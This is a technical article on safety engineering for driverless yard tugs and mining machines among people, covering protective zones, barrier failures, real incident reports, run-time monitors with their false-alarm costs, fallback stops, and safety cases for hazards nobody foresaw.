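The simulated site is a grid of 32 by 32 cells. Robots drive back and forth across it, while people walk through a strip 16 cells wide in the middle. In the static version, robots drive at half speed throughout the strip. In the dynamic version, they drive at full speed but may not enter the block of 3 by 3 cells around any person. The team counted the trips completed in 1,000 time steps and averaged the results over 10,000 runs.

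With the static zone and no people, a single robot completed 15.77 trips on average, which is close to the expected number. An average trip is about 41.5 cells long, and half of those cells take two steps each, so a trip lasts about 62 steps. Without the speed limit, a trip would last about 41.5 steps, and the robot could complete about 24 trips.

Dynamic zones keep most of this advantage when few people are around, but each additional person blocks more space. With ten robots, the advantage disappears at about 25 people, or at about nine if the blocked area around each person measures 5 by 5 cells.

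In both cases, the blocks would cover 225 of the strip's 512 cells if they did not overlap. This suggests a rough rule for faster people, that the advantage disappears when their blocks would cover about the same number of cells. The simulated walkers move at most one cell per step, the same as a robot at full speed. A cyclist moving three times as fast would need three free cells on every side, or a 7-by-7 block, so about five cyclists would cancel the advantage.

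Saffre and colleagues also simulated missing position updates. When one is missing, the system extends the zone to everywhere the person may have reached since the last update. Robots that avoid this whole area never enter someone's zone by mistake, but so much of the site may become off limits that they can hardly move. They complete more trips if they ignore the places where the person is unlikely to be, but they sometimes come too close to people. Saffre and colleagues do not currently recommend taking that risk.

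They conclude that high confidence matters more than precise positions. A robot can keep its distance from Alice without her exact position if there is a 99.9999% probability that she is at least 8 m away, whereas an 85% probability that she is 10 m to the south is not enough. But the simulated system always has a record of whose position is missing. It has no record of an unregistered visitor, so it creates no zone around them.

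### A visiting cyclist

The checklist by Malm and colleagues contains 17 groups of risk sources, several of which concern the barriers around the machine. Suppose a technician from another firm comes to repair a refrigerated container and crosses the yard by bicycle. The events in the table are invented, but they illustrate risks on the checklist.

| Barrier | What goes wrong | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
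| Gate | It stays open after a lorry has passed, and the technician rides in | The control system treats the area as empty |
| Tag | Nobody gives the technician one | Tugs keep no extra distance |
| Map | Builders have moved the cycle crossing, but the map shows the old one | A tug slows down in the wrong place |
| Emergency access | A fire crew opens a closed gate, and the technician leaves through it | People cross an area where tugs may still be running |
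| Sensors at the crossing | The bicycle comes out too fast from behind a container | The tug brakes late or not at all |

Keeping the emergency gate shut could be worse, because people may need to get out quickly. The site therefore needs a reliable way to stop the tugs before anyone opens the gate.

Outdated or incomplete information about roads has contributed to a collision. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a driverless mining truck about to turn right at an intersection that existed in the control system but had no signs or markings on the ground. A water cart was coming the other way. The truck detected the cart but, travelling at about 40 km/h, could not prevent the collision, which slightly injured the cart's driver. The cart had a display for following the truck's path, but the driver was not fully aware of where the truck was going.

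People also bypass entry controls when they think it is safe. *Significant Incident Report No. 214* (WorkSafe WA, 2015) describes a collision that year in which supervisors watched an empty haul truck leave a single-lane area, assumed it was safe to drive in for a brief inspection, and did not follow the entry procedure. A loaded truck hit their vehicle on the way out. The trucks were apparently conventional, but supervisors could make the same mistake around driverless machines.

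Several barriers together can look safer than they are. Suppose the gate, the tag and the safety briefing each fail for one visitor in 20, and the yard has 50 visitors a day. If the failures are independent, all three fail for one visitor in 8,000, or about once every 160 days. But a technician who follows a lorry through the gate also misses the tag and the briefing. If all the failures happen this way, two or three people a day get past all three barriers.

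### The collision at Wilpinjong

On 27 May 2019, a driverless bulldozer reversed into a manned excavator at the Wilpinjong coal mine in Australia. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019) describes the collision in detail. These machines are much heavier than most yard vehicles, but the mine relied on similar barriers.

The bulldozers pushed loose rock along parallel slots in an area about 300 m long and 135 m wide. One person in a trailer supervised all of them through cameras. A bank of loose material was supposed to separate the slots from the strip behind them, where the excavator worked, and a rule kept manned machines out of any slot in use. Crossing an outer geofence set off an alarm in vehicles with the right equipment, and an inner geofence stopped any bulldozer from leaving. Neither helped, because the excavator had been inside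 both throughout the shift.

The excavator did not have the bulldozers' positioning system, and a damaged sensor had disabled the other locating system on board. Neither the bulldozers nor their operator could locate it. The excavator driver relied on radio contact and on keeping the bulldozers in sight, but piles of material restricted the view. After lunch, the driver and the people in charge of the bulldozers discussed the afternoon's work but not where each bulldozer was. The driver thought the bulldozers had all left the northern part of the area.

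At about 1:40 p.m., the excavator moved past the end of the bank and into slot 16 while a bulldozer was reversing towards it. The trainee supervising the bulldozers was dealing with a fault in another one. The bulldozer pushed the 120-tonne excavator about 1.5 m sideways into the foot of the rock face, then hit it several more times as it kept driving towards its programmed position. The bulldozer stopped after about 14 seconds, once its tracks had been slipping for five seconds.

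The driver tried to call on the radio, but the channel was busy. According to the NSW Resources Regulator's *Dozer and excavator collision* (2019), the driver had no other means of stopping the bulldozer. The driver was uninjured but needed help to get out because the collision had damaged the ladder.

The bulldozer apparently could not detect a machine unless it received that machine's position. A tug that keeps its distance only from tagged people would likewise miss the visiting technician if untagged, so it also needs a protective zone of its own. The geofences recorded vehicles crossing a line, which does not show who is already inside. After the collision, the regulator urged mines to use physical barriers suited to the equipment and to have supervisors inspect work in and around such areas.

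### What restriction costs

Fraunhofer IML points out that enclosed areas force vehicles onto cumbersome routes and that low speeds make long journeys inefficient. Small sites have the most trouble keeping automated machines separate from other traffic. Tiusanen and colleagues consider full automation preferable for safety, but expect small and medium-sized ports to need mixed traffic, partly because they handle smaller volumes and use each machine for several tasks. Their test case is a container terminal where about half a dozen automated machines share their routes with trucks, pedestrians and cyclists.

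Restrictions also take up workers' time. Someone who makes a three-minute detour around an automated lane four times a day loses an hour in a five-day week, and some workers will look for a gap in the fence instead. An operator who puts a crossing where people already cross may lose a little throughput, but will probably have fewer cyclists in places where the tugs are not set up to handle them.

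The operator can check whether people follow the rules by comparing the people that fixed cameras detect with the tags that the control system registers. If one person in ten has no tag, the tugs should not drive at a speed that is safe only when everyone has one.

In most yards, it makes sense to fence off the stretches where tugs have to drive fast or cannot detect people in time, and to leave the rest open at low speed. The ODD should include these restrictions, so that the operator consults the tug's maker before removing a fence or opening a new cycle gate.

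## Noticing unforeseen conditions in operation and falling back safely

Restrictions may stop protecting people if someone leaves a gate open or fog comes in halfway through a shift. A run-time monitor is a device or program that checks, while a machine is working, whether the conditions its designers relied on still apply, and triggers a response if they don't. Schleiss, Carella and Kurzidem (2022), in *Towards Continuous Safety Assurance for Autonomous Systems*, recommend such monitoring because designers cannot list every uncertainty. In their approach, the machine detects when it is exposed to an unknown hazard, reacts immediately and starts a redesign process.

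### Four kinds of check

The signals in the table are typical of such monitors, but the thresholds are invented.

| Check | Signal | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain (ODD) | Position, speed, rainfall, daylight | More than 4 mm of rain an hour | Slow down, finish the trip and wait |
| Sensor health | Laser reflections from a post at a known distance | No reflection in five scans in a row | Drive only as fast as the remaining sensors allow |
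| Out-of-distribution detection | Difference between an image and the training images | Greater than for 99% of the training images | Slow down and alert a person |
| Disagreement between sensing channels | Distance between the positions that laser and camera report | More than half a metre for three readings | Act on the more cautious reading |

An ODD monitor compares measured conditions with the limits in the specification. It usually consists of explicit rules, which engineers can verify more easily than a learned component, but it can check only conditions that are measured. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built one for software that finds the runway in camera images as an aircraft lands. Their ODD required clear weather, but the monitor checked only the aircraft's position and angles, because the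 images came without weather data. Similarly, a monitor cannot check a tug's limit of "moderate rain" unless the tug or the yard has a rain gauge.

A health monitor checks whether a sensor still delivers usable data. The post in the table would help with a failure described by Malm and colleagues, in which a machine drives on in fog without accounting for its reduced detection range. The post should be dark, because a reflective one returns much more light than a dark jacket, so the scanner could pass the check in fog too thick for it to detect a person wearing one. *Pioneering Situation-aware Autonomy and Safety for Off-Highway Machinery in Unpredictable Terrain*, a white paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, recommends filtering out poor data before any other software interprets it.

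Out-of-distribution detection flags inputs unlike the data on which a learned component was trained. Dario and colleagues used a simple version that measures four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are). The monitor rejects an image if any property has an extreme value compared with the training images. If the limits on each property exclude 1% of the training images, the monitor will reject up to 4% of them, even though the component was trained on them. More elaborate methods compare the network's internal calculations for a new input with those for the training data.

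The remaining check compares sensing channels with one another or with a prediction. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) describe a system that predicts each sensor's next reading. If one sensor's reading differs from the prediction, that sensor is probably at fault. If the readings from all the forward-facing cameras differ, low sun may be dazzling them. If the readings from most of the sensors differ, something in the surroundings has probably changed, such as a person appearing.

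If five independent sensors are each right 90% of the time, a majority vote among them is right 99.1% of the time. But if developers trained all five without any examples of a worker riding a pallet truck, all five may miss the rider, and their agreement will look like confirmation that the lane is clear.

### What false alarms cost

A monitor can miss an unfamiliar scene or raise a false alarm in a familiar one. Designers can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

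The invented yard log used earlier suggested that 0.12% of encounters would be of a new type, which is about 12 in the next 10,000, or in 50 days. Suppose a monitor detects 90% of these and also raises an alarm in 5% of familiar encounters. If f is the share of unfamiliar encounters, r the share of them that the monitor detects and q its false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

r·f / (r·f + q·(1 − f)) = 0.9 × 0.0012 / (0.9 × 0.0012 + 0.05 × 0.9988) ≈ 2%.

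In 50 days, the monitor raises about 11 real alarms and 499 false ones. The table shows the effect of other false-alarm rates if the tug stops for three minutes at each alarm while a person checks the scene.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real | Time lost to false alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 52% | Under 1 minute |
| 1% | 2 | 10% | 6 minutes |
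| 5% | 10 | 2% | 30 minutes |
| 64% | 128 | 0.2% | 6.4 hours |

Half an hour a day of checking alarms may be tolerable for one tug, but ten tugs would take five hours a day, and 98% of the alarms are false. People who check that many false alarms tend to release the tug without looking closely. If the checker wrongly dismisses half of the real alarms, the system as a whole catches 45% of unfamiliar encounters instead of 90%. In a University of York review, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) warn that too many false alarms make a system too slow and lead operators to distrust it. Bloomfield and colleagues add that overly sensitive monitors can cause unsafe behaviour, as with AWARD's emergency stops in rain.

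The monitor also misses about one new type of encounter every six weeks. If one new type in twenty is dangerous, as assumed earlier, the tug would meet a dangerous one without warning about every two years and three months, compared with every twelve weeks without a monitor. That would be a large improvement if the monitor detects dangerous encounters as reliably as harmless ones.

### Error rates measured in 2026

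The 64% in the table comes from a real monitor, though it was tested on road recordings rather than in yards. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes a program that watches the internal calculations of a lidar-based detector over several scans and raises an alarm when the detector has probably missed an object. Its false-alarm rate was 24% when it caught half of the failures, 64% when it caught 90% and 76% when it caught 95%. About 15% of all scans contained a missed object, compared with 20% of the scans that set off an alarm at the 90% setting, so the alarm added little information. *TRIM* presents the monitor as an additional signal that needs little computation, not as a safety mechanism on its own.

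*DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) tested the detection of unknown objects in conditions closer to those of a yard. The team recorded lidar and camera data in places including parking lots and industrial areas, at night and in clear weather, rain and snow. The unknown objects included ladders, office chairs and shopping carts. When the programs caught 95% of the laser points on unknown objects, the best one also wrongly flagged 33% of the points on known things as unknown, and the others flagged 46% to 100%. Adding camera images did not consistently help.

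Some camera methods do far better on benchmarks. *LARAD* (2026) reports false-positive rates of 2.51% for unusual objects and 0.07% for small obstacles, again while catching 95%. But such benchmarks usually count only the road area of each image. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026) found that a different detector's false-positive rate rose from 1.8% in the road area to 70% in the full image. A tug maker could avoid these alarms by limiting the monitor to the lane, but the monitor then could not detect a cyclist riding out from between two trailers until the cyclist entered the lane.

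These percentages are shares of pixels, laser points or whole scans, so they cannot directly replace the rate per encounter in the worked example. A few wrongly flagged pixels need not stop a tug, but a camera that takes ten images a second produces 288,000 in an eight-hour shift, and a false alarm in 0.1% of them would mean 288 alarms. Designers can require several alarms in a row before the tug reacts, but this delays its reaction.

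Combining monitors catches more errors but also adds false alarms. Dario and colleagues tested a runway detector with an ODD monitor, an out-of-distribution monitor and a third monitor that checks the detector's internal state. The detector made an error in 20% of the test images. Together, the monitors caught about half of these errors, but they also rejected 31% of all images even though the detector had handled these correctly. About three in four rejections were therefore unnecessary, and Dario and colleagues consider this performance insufficient for safety-critical use.

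The performance of their out-of-distribution monitor also varied widely with the type of disturbance. In thick artificial fog, it caught nearly all the detector's errors but rejected 95% of the images. With a medium frosted blur, perhaps the closest test to a misted lens, it caught only 6 of every 39 errors.

### The cyclist who triggers no alarm

Monitors are meant to detect unforeseen conditions, but their designers have to choose the signals and thresholds beforehand. A monitor therefore helps only if an unforeseen condition changes something its designers thought to measure.

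A tug's designers might assume that anyone crossing its path moves at 1.6 m/s. Then, on a dry, bright morning, a cyclist approaches from the side at 5 m/s. Conditions are within the operational design domain (ODD) and the sensors are clean. The training images contain thousands of cyclists, so the out-of-distribution score is low, and the laser and camera agree on the cyclist's position. None of these checks raises an alarm, because the fault is in the assumed speed, which none of them tests.

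Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) provide evidence in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* that software often fails on ordinary-looking inputs. They used a detector that found 64.3% of the people in a set of everyday photographs, and tried to reject the photographs in which it had missed someone. Three standard out-of-distribution methods, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, raised the detector's success rate on the remaining photographs only to between 65.1% and 65.5%. A monitor trained specifically on the detector's failures to find people raised it to 84.5%.

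The gain is substantial, but the team had to decide in advance to monitor for missed people, and needed labelled examples of such misses. The monitor also would not help with the cyclist in the example, because the detector finds the cyclist correctly and the error comes later, in the prediction.

Checking motion could reveal a wrong speed. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) describes a monitor that compares a road user's predicted path with the path it actually takes. Users choose the average time between false alarms, and a longer interval generally means slower detection. Fraunhofer IESE has a similar idea, which it calls surprise. If large prediction errors persist, the machine should carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre.

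For the cyclist at 5 m/s, the gap between the predicted and actual positions grows by 34 cm every tenth of a second. If the tug measures ten times a second and raises an alarm after three readings in a row with a gap of more than half a metre, the alarm comes after 0.4 seconds. AWARD's baggage tractor then needs about 2 seconds to stop from 15 km/h, so the cyclist would have to be visible about 12 m before reaching the tractor's path. This is often possible in an open yard, but between parked trailers the cyclist may appear less than 2 m away, too late for the alarm to prevent a collision.

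Hodge and colleagues also caution against equating unfamiliar with unsafe. They cite a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling may make its software highly uncertain, although the colour has nothing to do with collisions. Conversely, an unfamiliar object can have much the same shape and texture as a familiar one, so these features do not show that it is unfamiliar.

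According to Hodge and colleagues' review, out-of-distribution detection can support several parts of a safety argument. During development, it can help show whether the training data cover the ODD. In operation, it can provide evidence that the designers' assumptions still hold, and repeated alarms can prompt designers to revise the ODD, the software and the safety case. Hodge and colleagues want developers to state the required detection and false-alarm rates as numbers instead of asking for a "robust" detector. They add that very few published methods come with running times, and even fewer with worst-case running times. A good detection rate is also weak evidence of safety until someone has traced how a missed input affects the whole machine.

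### When a stop is safe

A fallback stop is the halt or other low-risk state that a machine enters when it can no longer rely on normal operation. For a slow tug on level ground, with a stable load and nobody close behind, halting is usually the right choice. In other places, including parts of work yards, halting creates a new danger. Fraunhofer IESE cites robots in disaster response and machines climbing a hill, which cannot easily stop and may have to continue to avoid severe consequences.

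A tug and trailer 16 m long need about 8 seconds to clear a 5 m wide rail crossing at 10 km/h. If a monitor stops them during that time because of an odd-looking shadow, they are left standing on the track. The tug should therefore complete its checks before the crossing and enter only if there is room on the far side. Once on the track, it should halt for a person in its way but not for an uncertain image. If it does halt there, it must signal the rail operator automatically.

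A tug that stops unexpectedly under a crane may be standing beneath a container that is being lowered. Driving on without working sensors could be just as dangerous for people nearby. It is better to connect the two machines so that the crane can lower its load only while the tug confirms that it is in the right position. The crane then also stops if the connection is lost.

When a truck is following a tug, harder braking by the tug increases the risk of a rear collision. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 15 km/h, and the truck's driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 2.5 m/s². The driver needs a gap of about 5.5 m to avoid hitting the tug if it brakes at 4 m/s², but only about 2 m if it brakes at 1.5 m/s². The tug should brake hard despite this risk when a person is directly ahead, but a dirty lens or an unfamiliar image usually justifies only the gentler stop. The designers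 therefore need a separate response for each kind of alarm.

Stopping also takes time, and the monitor accounts for part of it. De Martino and colleagues report that the original version of their detector processed only about four images a second on a computer small enough for a vehicle. A cyclist riding at 5 m/s travels 1.2 m while that version processes one image. Their faster version handles up to 75 images a second, which reduces this distance to about 7 cm. Most of the remaining delay then comes from confirming the alarm and braking.

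Monitors therefore work best for conditions that develop over seconds or minutes, such as fog, a dirty scanner or a blocked lane. When a person appears suddenly, the tug still depends on its protective zone and on already driving slowly enough.

### Reduced modes and remote decisions

Instead of halting, a machine can continue in a reduced mode, with lower speed or fewer functions. This makes false alarms much less disruptive. If a tug responds to a doubtful image by slowing from 15 to 5 km/h for 20 seconds, it loses about 13 seconds instead of the three minutes it would lose by halting. With ten false alarms a day, it loses about 2 minutes instead of 30, and nobody has to check the alarms.

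The European project LogiSmile demonstrated a reduced mode with a remote operator in Hamburg in 2022. *Runtime Safety Assurance of Autonomous Vehicles used for Last-mile Delivery* (Aslam, Aniculaesei and colleagues, 2023) describes the test, in which an electric delivery vehicle drove itself between three delivery points in an enclosed car park. An onboard monitor calculated a safe zone around the vehicle from its speed and steering angle, used lidar to check the zone for obstacles, and checked that the camera images were valid.

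The team parked another vehicle so that it narrowed the route between two delivery points. The monitor detected it and triggered an emergency stop, and the delivery vehicle halted 1 m away. A remote operator in a control room checked the live camera and lidar data and selected a mode with a lower speed and a smaller safe zone, in which the vehicle drove itself through the gap. The monitor could stop the vehicle on its own, but after an emergency stop only the operator could decide how it should continue.

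This division of work is sensible because a halted vehicle gives a person time to think. However, the demonstration involved only one staged obstacle and did not test whether the vehicle could recognise something new. The vehicle stopped as it would have done for any object that the lidar detected in its safe zone. The team had designed a separate monitor for unknown situations but did not implement it in the project.

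A smaller zone also provides less protection if someone steps out from behind the parked vehicle. With the braking and reaction time of AWARD's tractor, a machine with a side margin of 1.35 m can stop in time for a walker when travelling at up to 4.9 km/h. If the margin shrinks to 0.7 m, that speed falls to 1.2 km/h. An operator who selects the reduced mode should therefore first check the hidden space behind the obstacle, which the vehicle's cameras may not show.

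### Should a machine always assume the worst?

Fraunhofer IESE argues that always assuming the worst case restricts off-road machines too much, because the worst case rarely occurs. Its white paper proposes software that would estimate the likelihood of risky situations, such as pedestrians being nearby, and adjust the machine's safety settings during operation. Engineers would have to prove beforehand that each permitted change is safe.

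With reliable information about where cyclists are, a yard operator could let the baggage tractor drive faster elsewhere. In the earlier calculation with improved brakes and a 3 m margin, the tractor could drive at 23 km/h and still stop for a walker, but at only 4.3 km/h for a cyclist. If it assumed a cyclist behind every trailer all day, it would spend most of its time driving slowly past empty gaps.

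But a tug that speeds up relies on an estimate that may be wrong in the situations nobody foresaw, and the white paper gives no error rates for such estimates. The SaLsA project's rule, to drive slowly past a gap unless a sensor confirms that the gap is empty, is therefore safer than driving fast until an alarm sounds. If the tug drives fast by default, a failed sensor or a lost connection can leave it approaching a cyclist at full speed.

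## Arguing for safety when some hazards remain unknown

Fences, tests and monitors make a driverless tug less dangerous, but some hazards will still be unknown when it starts work. Someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable, and the safety case contains the reasons for that decision. An invented case with a single claim can show how such an argument works and where it can fail.

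### A safety case for one claim

The claim is that the tug does not injure a cyclist in this yard. The tug hauls trailers along a fenced lane with three crossings for cyclists. It drives at no more than 10 km/h, reacts within half a second and brakes at 2 m/s², so it needs at most 1.9 seconds to stop. Fixed scanners cover the last 15 m of each approach to a crossing. A cyclist at 25 km/h takes 2.2 seconds to ride that far, which leaves about a quarter of a second to spare.

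Taken literally, the claim that the tug is safe covers every future shift, so no evidence could establish it. The operator must therefore specify an acceptable risk, for example one injured cyclist in 1,000 years of work by a single tug. To support that figure on its own, an operating record would need about 3,000 years of tug work without such an injury, so the argument has to rely mainly on how the tug and the yard work.

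| Subclaim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclists enter the lane only at the three crossings | Fence inspections and gate records | The gates stay shut |
| The scanners detect everyone who approaches a crossing | Test runs with different riders, by day and night and in rain | Every rider, and anything they pull, is tall enough to detect |
| The tug stops before the cyclist reaches its path | Brake tests on wet ground with the heaviest trailer | Nobody rides faster than 25 km/h |
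| The tug stops before the crossing if a scanner or the network fails | Tests in which engineers cover and disconnect scanners | The tug recognises every such failure |

The engineers also need to check that the four subclaims together establish the main claim. Suppose the tug stops correctly but leaves its trailer across the crossing, and a cyclist rides into the side of the trailer in the dark. All four subclaims are true, yet the cyclist is hurt. The engineers could add lights along the trailer or add a subclaim that the tug enters a crossing only when no cyclist is near.

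### An open gate, an unlisted object and a fast rider

Suppose a contractor props open a maintenance gate between two crossings, and a cyclist rides through it. That stretch has no fixed scanners, so the subclaims about the fence, detection and stopping all fail. A switch on every gate could halt the tugs on that stretch until someone has shut the gate and checked the lane. The evidence would be a test of each switch and several weeks of camera recordings that show no cyclist between the crossings. But somebody could still tape over a switch or lift a bicycle over the fence, and the recordings can't rule out a cyclist getting in later.

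The next cyclist is pulling a low, flat trailer loaded with pipes, a case nobody had listed. The scanners detect the rider and the tug stops. Once the rider has crossed, the scanners detect nothing, because the trailer is below the area they scan. The tug sets off, catches the trailer and pulls the rider down. Tests with low objects would reveal this fault, and a second scanner nearer the ground could correct it. Engineers can also repeat the tests with the software's object types disabled, to check that detection does not depend on classifying the object. These measures do not rule out another object going undetected for a reason nobody has imagined.

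The assumed speed is easier to investigate, because the engineers know what to measure. They chose 25 km/h because the motor of an ordinary European pedelec cuts out at that speed, but the rider can pedal faster, especially downhill. The tug can stop in time for someone riding at 28 km/h but not at 35. If the scanners time 2,000 riders and none exceeds 25 km/h, up to 0.15% of riders could still be faster, by the zero-failure bound. With 50 cyclists a day crossing while a tug is approaching, there could be one such rider every 13 days. Slowing the tug to 7.5 km/h near crossings would protect riders at up to 35 km/h. Someone might still ride even faster, perhaps after the employer buys different bicycles.

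### What three frameworks ask about unknown hazards

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, from the University of York (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), provides argument templates for structuring a safety case. The templates divide the main claim into two parts, that the machine is sufficiently safe within its defined operating context and that it remains sufficiently safe outside it.

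Inside the defined context, some scenarios will be missing from the developers' list. SACE calls for confidence that as few as possible are missing. The developers should have people with different experience, such as night-shift workers, review the list, use simulations to help them understand it, and compare it with field data. Outside the defined context, the developers have to show that the machine recognises the boundary and has a strategy for keeping risk low. If snow starts to fall, the strategy helps only if the tug detects the change.

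The guidance from Hawkins and colleagues is not entirely consistent about unknown scenarios. They write that nobody can specify every scenario in a complex, open environment, but their template includes the claim that the relevant ones are "completely and correctly identified". A tug maker would do better to claim that its search for scenarios was thorough, describe that search, and state what protection remains if it missed something.

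UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, is meant for evaluating safety cases. According to *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024), the standard uses questions to prompt engineers to consider particular issues. It also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that can reveal when a claim in the safety case may be false. An assessor might therefore accept that the tug's list of objects is incomplete, but ask which measurement would reveal a serious omission. The standard concentrates on road vehicles, although its framework is more general.

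Wagner and Carlan's Open Autonomy framework, from the American company Edge Case Research, builds on UL 4600 and provides a template for a safety argument in three parts, which cover the organisation and its safety culture, the engineering, and the machine's operation. The response to newly discovered hazards is therefore part of the argument. SACE covers only work before deployment and leaves later safety management to other guidance. It also takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given, whereas Wagner and Carlan expect the organisation to justify its criteria for acceptable risk.

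The frameworks are compatible, so the tug maker could use SACE to search for hazards before release and the Open Autonomy framework to organise the work that follows. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that an industry panel similarly recommended combining tests, operational data, monitoring and fallback strategies.

Makers of industrial machines seldom write safety cases, however. Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025), in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, found no detailed published example for AI in machinery. They recommend the method but acknowledge that little empirical evidence supports its value, partly because experiments would be expensive. They also doubt that following the available guidance guarantees a strong argument. Even a well-organised safety case can omit a hazard such as the trailer full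 of pipes.

### Outrider's 200,000 hazards

In July 2025 the American company Outrider announced a safety system for its driverless yard trucks, with 14 mechanisms addressing more than 200,000 hazards. According to The Robot Report's *Outrider designs safety system for autonomous yard trucks* (2025), the mechanisms include redundant hazard detection, backup hardware and continuous health monitoring. They can override unsafe behaviour and stop a truck weighing up to 36 tonnes.

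The number is some evidence that the company has examined its trucks systematically, but it depends on how finely engineers divide hazards, and Outrider did not explain in the announcement how it counted them. Fifty vehicle functions, each with 20 ways to fail in 200 situations, would give 200,000 combinations. Listing day and night separately would double the total without identifying any new danger. Even a list that long can omit a hazard, such as a cyclist with a low trailer.

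The small number of mechanisms is more encouraging. If each hazard has one mechanism, each mechanism addresses more than 14,000 hazards on average, so it must respond to something those hazards share. A device that stops the truck for any object in its path can also protect people the hazard list left out. A buyer should find out what each mechanism needs to detect and test the mechanism with objects that Outrider's engineers did not choose.

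A buyer could have two teams search for hazards independently, then use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many hazards both missed. Suppose one team finds 200 hazards, the other finds 150, and 120 appear on both lists. The second team has found 60% of the first team's hazards. If it found the same share of all hazards, the total would be 150/0.6, or 250. The teams found 230 different hazards between them, so both would have missed about 20. The number missed is probably higher, because people with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

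In a preliminary assessment, the testing company TÜV SÜD found that Outrider's method met the requirements of TÜV SÜD's own framework for autonomous vehicles. Outrider was still gathering evidence that it had put the method into practice effectively, so the assessment supports the method more than the performance of a finished truck.

Outrider's technology chief, Vittorio Ziparo, said the company developed its own approach because yard automation lacked standards. One standard, ISO 3691-4, does cover driverless industrial trucks, but not towed trailers or the extra hazards of public zones. Outrider started from ISO 21448 and another road-vehicle standard, ISO 26262, which covers failures of electronic systems. It still has to show that evidence produced under those standards is valid in a yard.

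### Revising the case after release

The tug's safety case contains predictions about the yard, some of which may prove wrong in operation. A cautious operator would start with a safety driver on board, then run without one at low speed in daylight, and add night work and higher speeds later. The evidence needed for each stage should be agreed before it begins, when there is less pressure to keep a popular machine running.

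Wagner and Carlan check such predictions with safety performance indicators. Some measure harm or near misses directly. Others, such as a sensor's failure rate, give earlier warning. The table lists hypothetical indicators for the tug.

| Assumption | Field indicator | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody rides faster than 25 km/h | A scanner records a faster rider | Limit tugs to 7.5 km/h near crossings |
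| The gates stay shut | A camera detects a cyclist between crossings | Halt the tugs on that stretch |
| The fixed scanners detect everyone | A tug detects someone the fixed scanners missed | Close that crossing to tugs and save the recordings |
| Near misses stay at about two a month | Seven or more near misses in a month | Halt the whole fleet |

If near misses occur independently at an average of two a month, chance alone will produce seven or more in about one month in 220. A seventh report in a month is therefore good reason to suspect that something has changed. The change may only be that workers have become more willing to report, so the investigators should also check the recordings.

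Poddey and colleagues turn this kind of revision into a repeatable procedure. Engineers start with the losses they must prevent, such as injury to a cyclist, and derive constraints on the tug's behaviour. They list the assumptions behind their model of the yard, then devise monitors for the assumptions and constraints. They plan how the tug should recover, or reduce its functions, when a monitor detects a problem. Finally, they compare their evidence with quality criteria.

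Any of these steps can introduce another assumption, so the engineers keep revising until a complete pass adds none. For instance, an alarm for fast riders relies on the scanner's clock. The engineers add a clock check, which relies on a time signal from the network. If the tug already stops when the network fails, they can end the pass there. If they cannot make the argument consistent, they go back to an earlier design decision. They might replace the crossing with an underpass instead of adjusting the scanners again.

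If every assumption is correct, the design should work as predicted, and if one is wrong, an enforced constraint may still protect people. For example, a barrier that closes the cycle path before a tug arrives can protect someone riding at 35 km/h. Poddey and colleagues describe the procedure in formal algorithms but report no trial on a real machine. They also acknowledge that tracking so many connected assumptions was well beyond the tools available when they wrote in 2019.

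When an indicator contradicts the safety case, the operator has to decide how much of the operation to stop. An open gate may affect one stretch of lane, but a fault in the tracking software affects every tug that uses it. Wagner and Carlan include grounding the fleet among the possible responses, though they admit balancing safety against availability is difficult. It makes sense to give the site's safety officer the power to halt the tugs without approval from the people responsible for throughput. Restarting them should require an explanation of the event and evidence that the correction works.

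Engineers also need to review the case after every update. Suppose new software recognises cyclists more accurately but increases the tug's reaction time from 0.5 to 0.8 seconds, while the brakes stay the same. The tug now takes 2.19 seconds to stop, but a rider at 25 km/h reaches its path in 2.16 seconds, so the subclaim about stopping is no longer true.

Wagner and Carlan want software to trace such effects through links between the parts of the machine and the safety case. Engineers could then repeat the stopping tests without inspecting the fence again. But the software can follow only links that somebody has recorded. Running a short set of tests on the whole tug after every update, including one in which a dummy cyclist crosses its path, provides some protection against links that nobody recorded.

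### Learning at other people's risk

One objection to revision after release is that engineers learn about hazards by exposing workers and visitors to them. Employees may not feel free to refuse, and a visiting cyclist may not know that a trial is under way. These people could be injured, while the operator gets most of the benefit.

Poddey and colleagues strengthen this objection by identifying a class of faults that neither planned tests nor monitors can reveal, and that people discover only when the faults cause an unacceptable loss. More careful engineering can make such losses rarer, but it cannot guarantee that none of them will involve an injury.

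However, engineers can learn much of what they need without a driverless tug. Before the first one arrives, fixed cameras can measure how fast cyclists ride. Engineers can also mount the driverless tug's sensors on a human-driven one and compare what the software would have done with what the driver did. This would expose many mistakes without giving the software control of the brakes, though it would not show how people change their behaviour around a driverless machine.

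Near misses can reveal other faults before they cause injuries, and speed limits can make the collisions that still happen less severe. A safety driver also helps, but the Tempe crash showed that this safeguard fails when the driver stops watching. Wagner and Carlan reject the idea that developers may set low initial safety goals because later updates will fix the problems. If developers know that a machine can't stop for cyclists, they have reason to delay deployment or keep cyclists out rather than wait for an accident before investigating.

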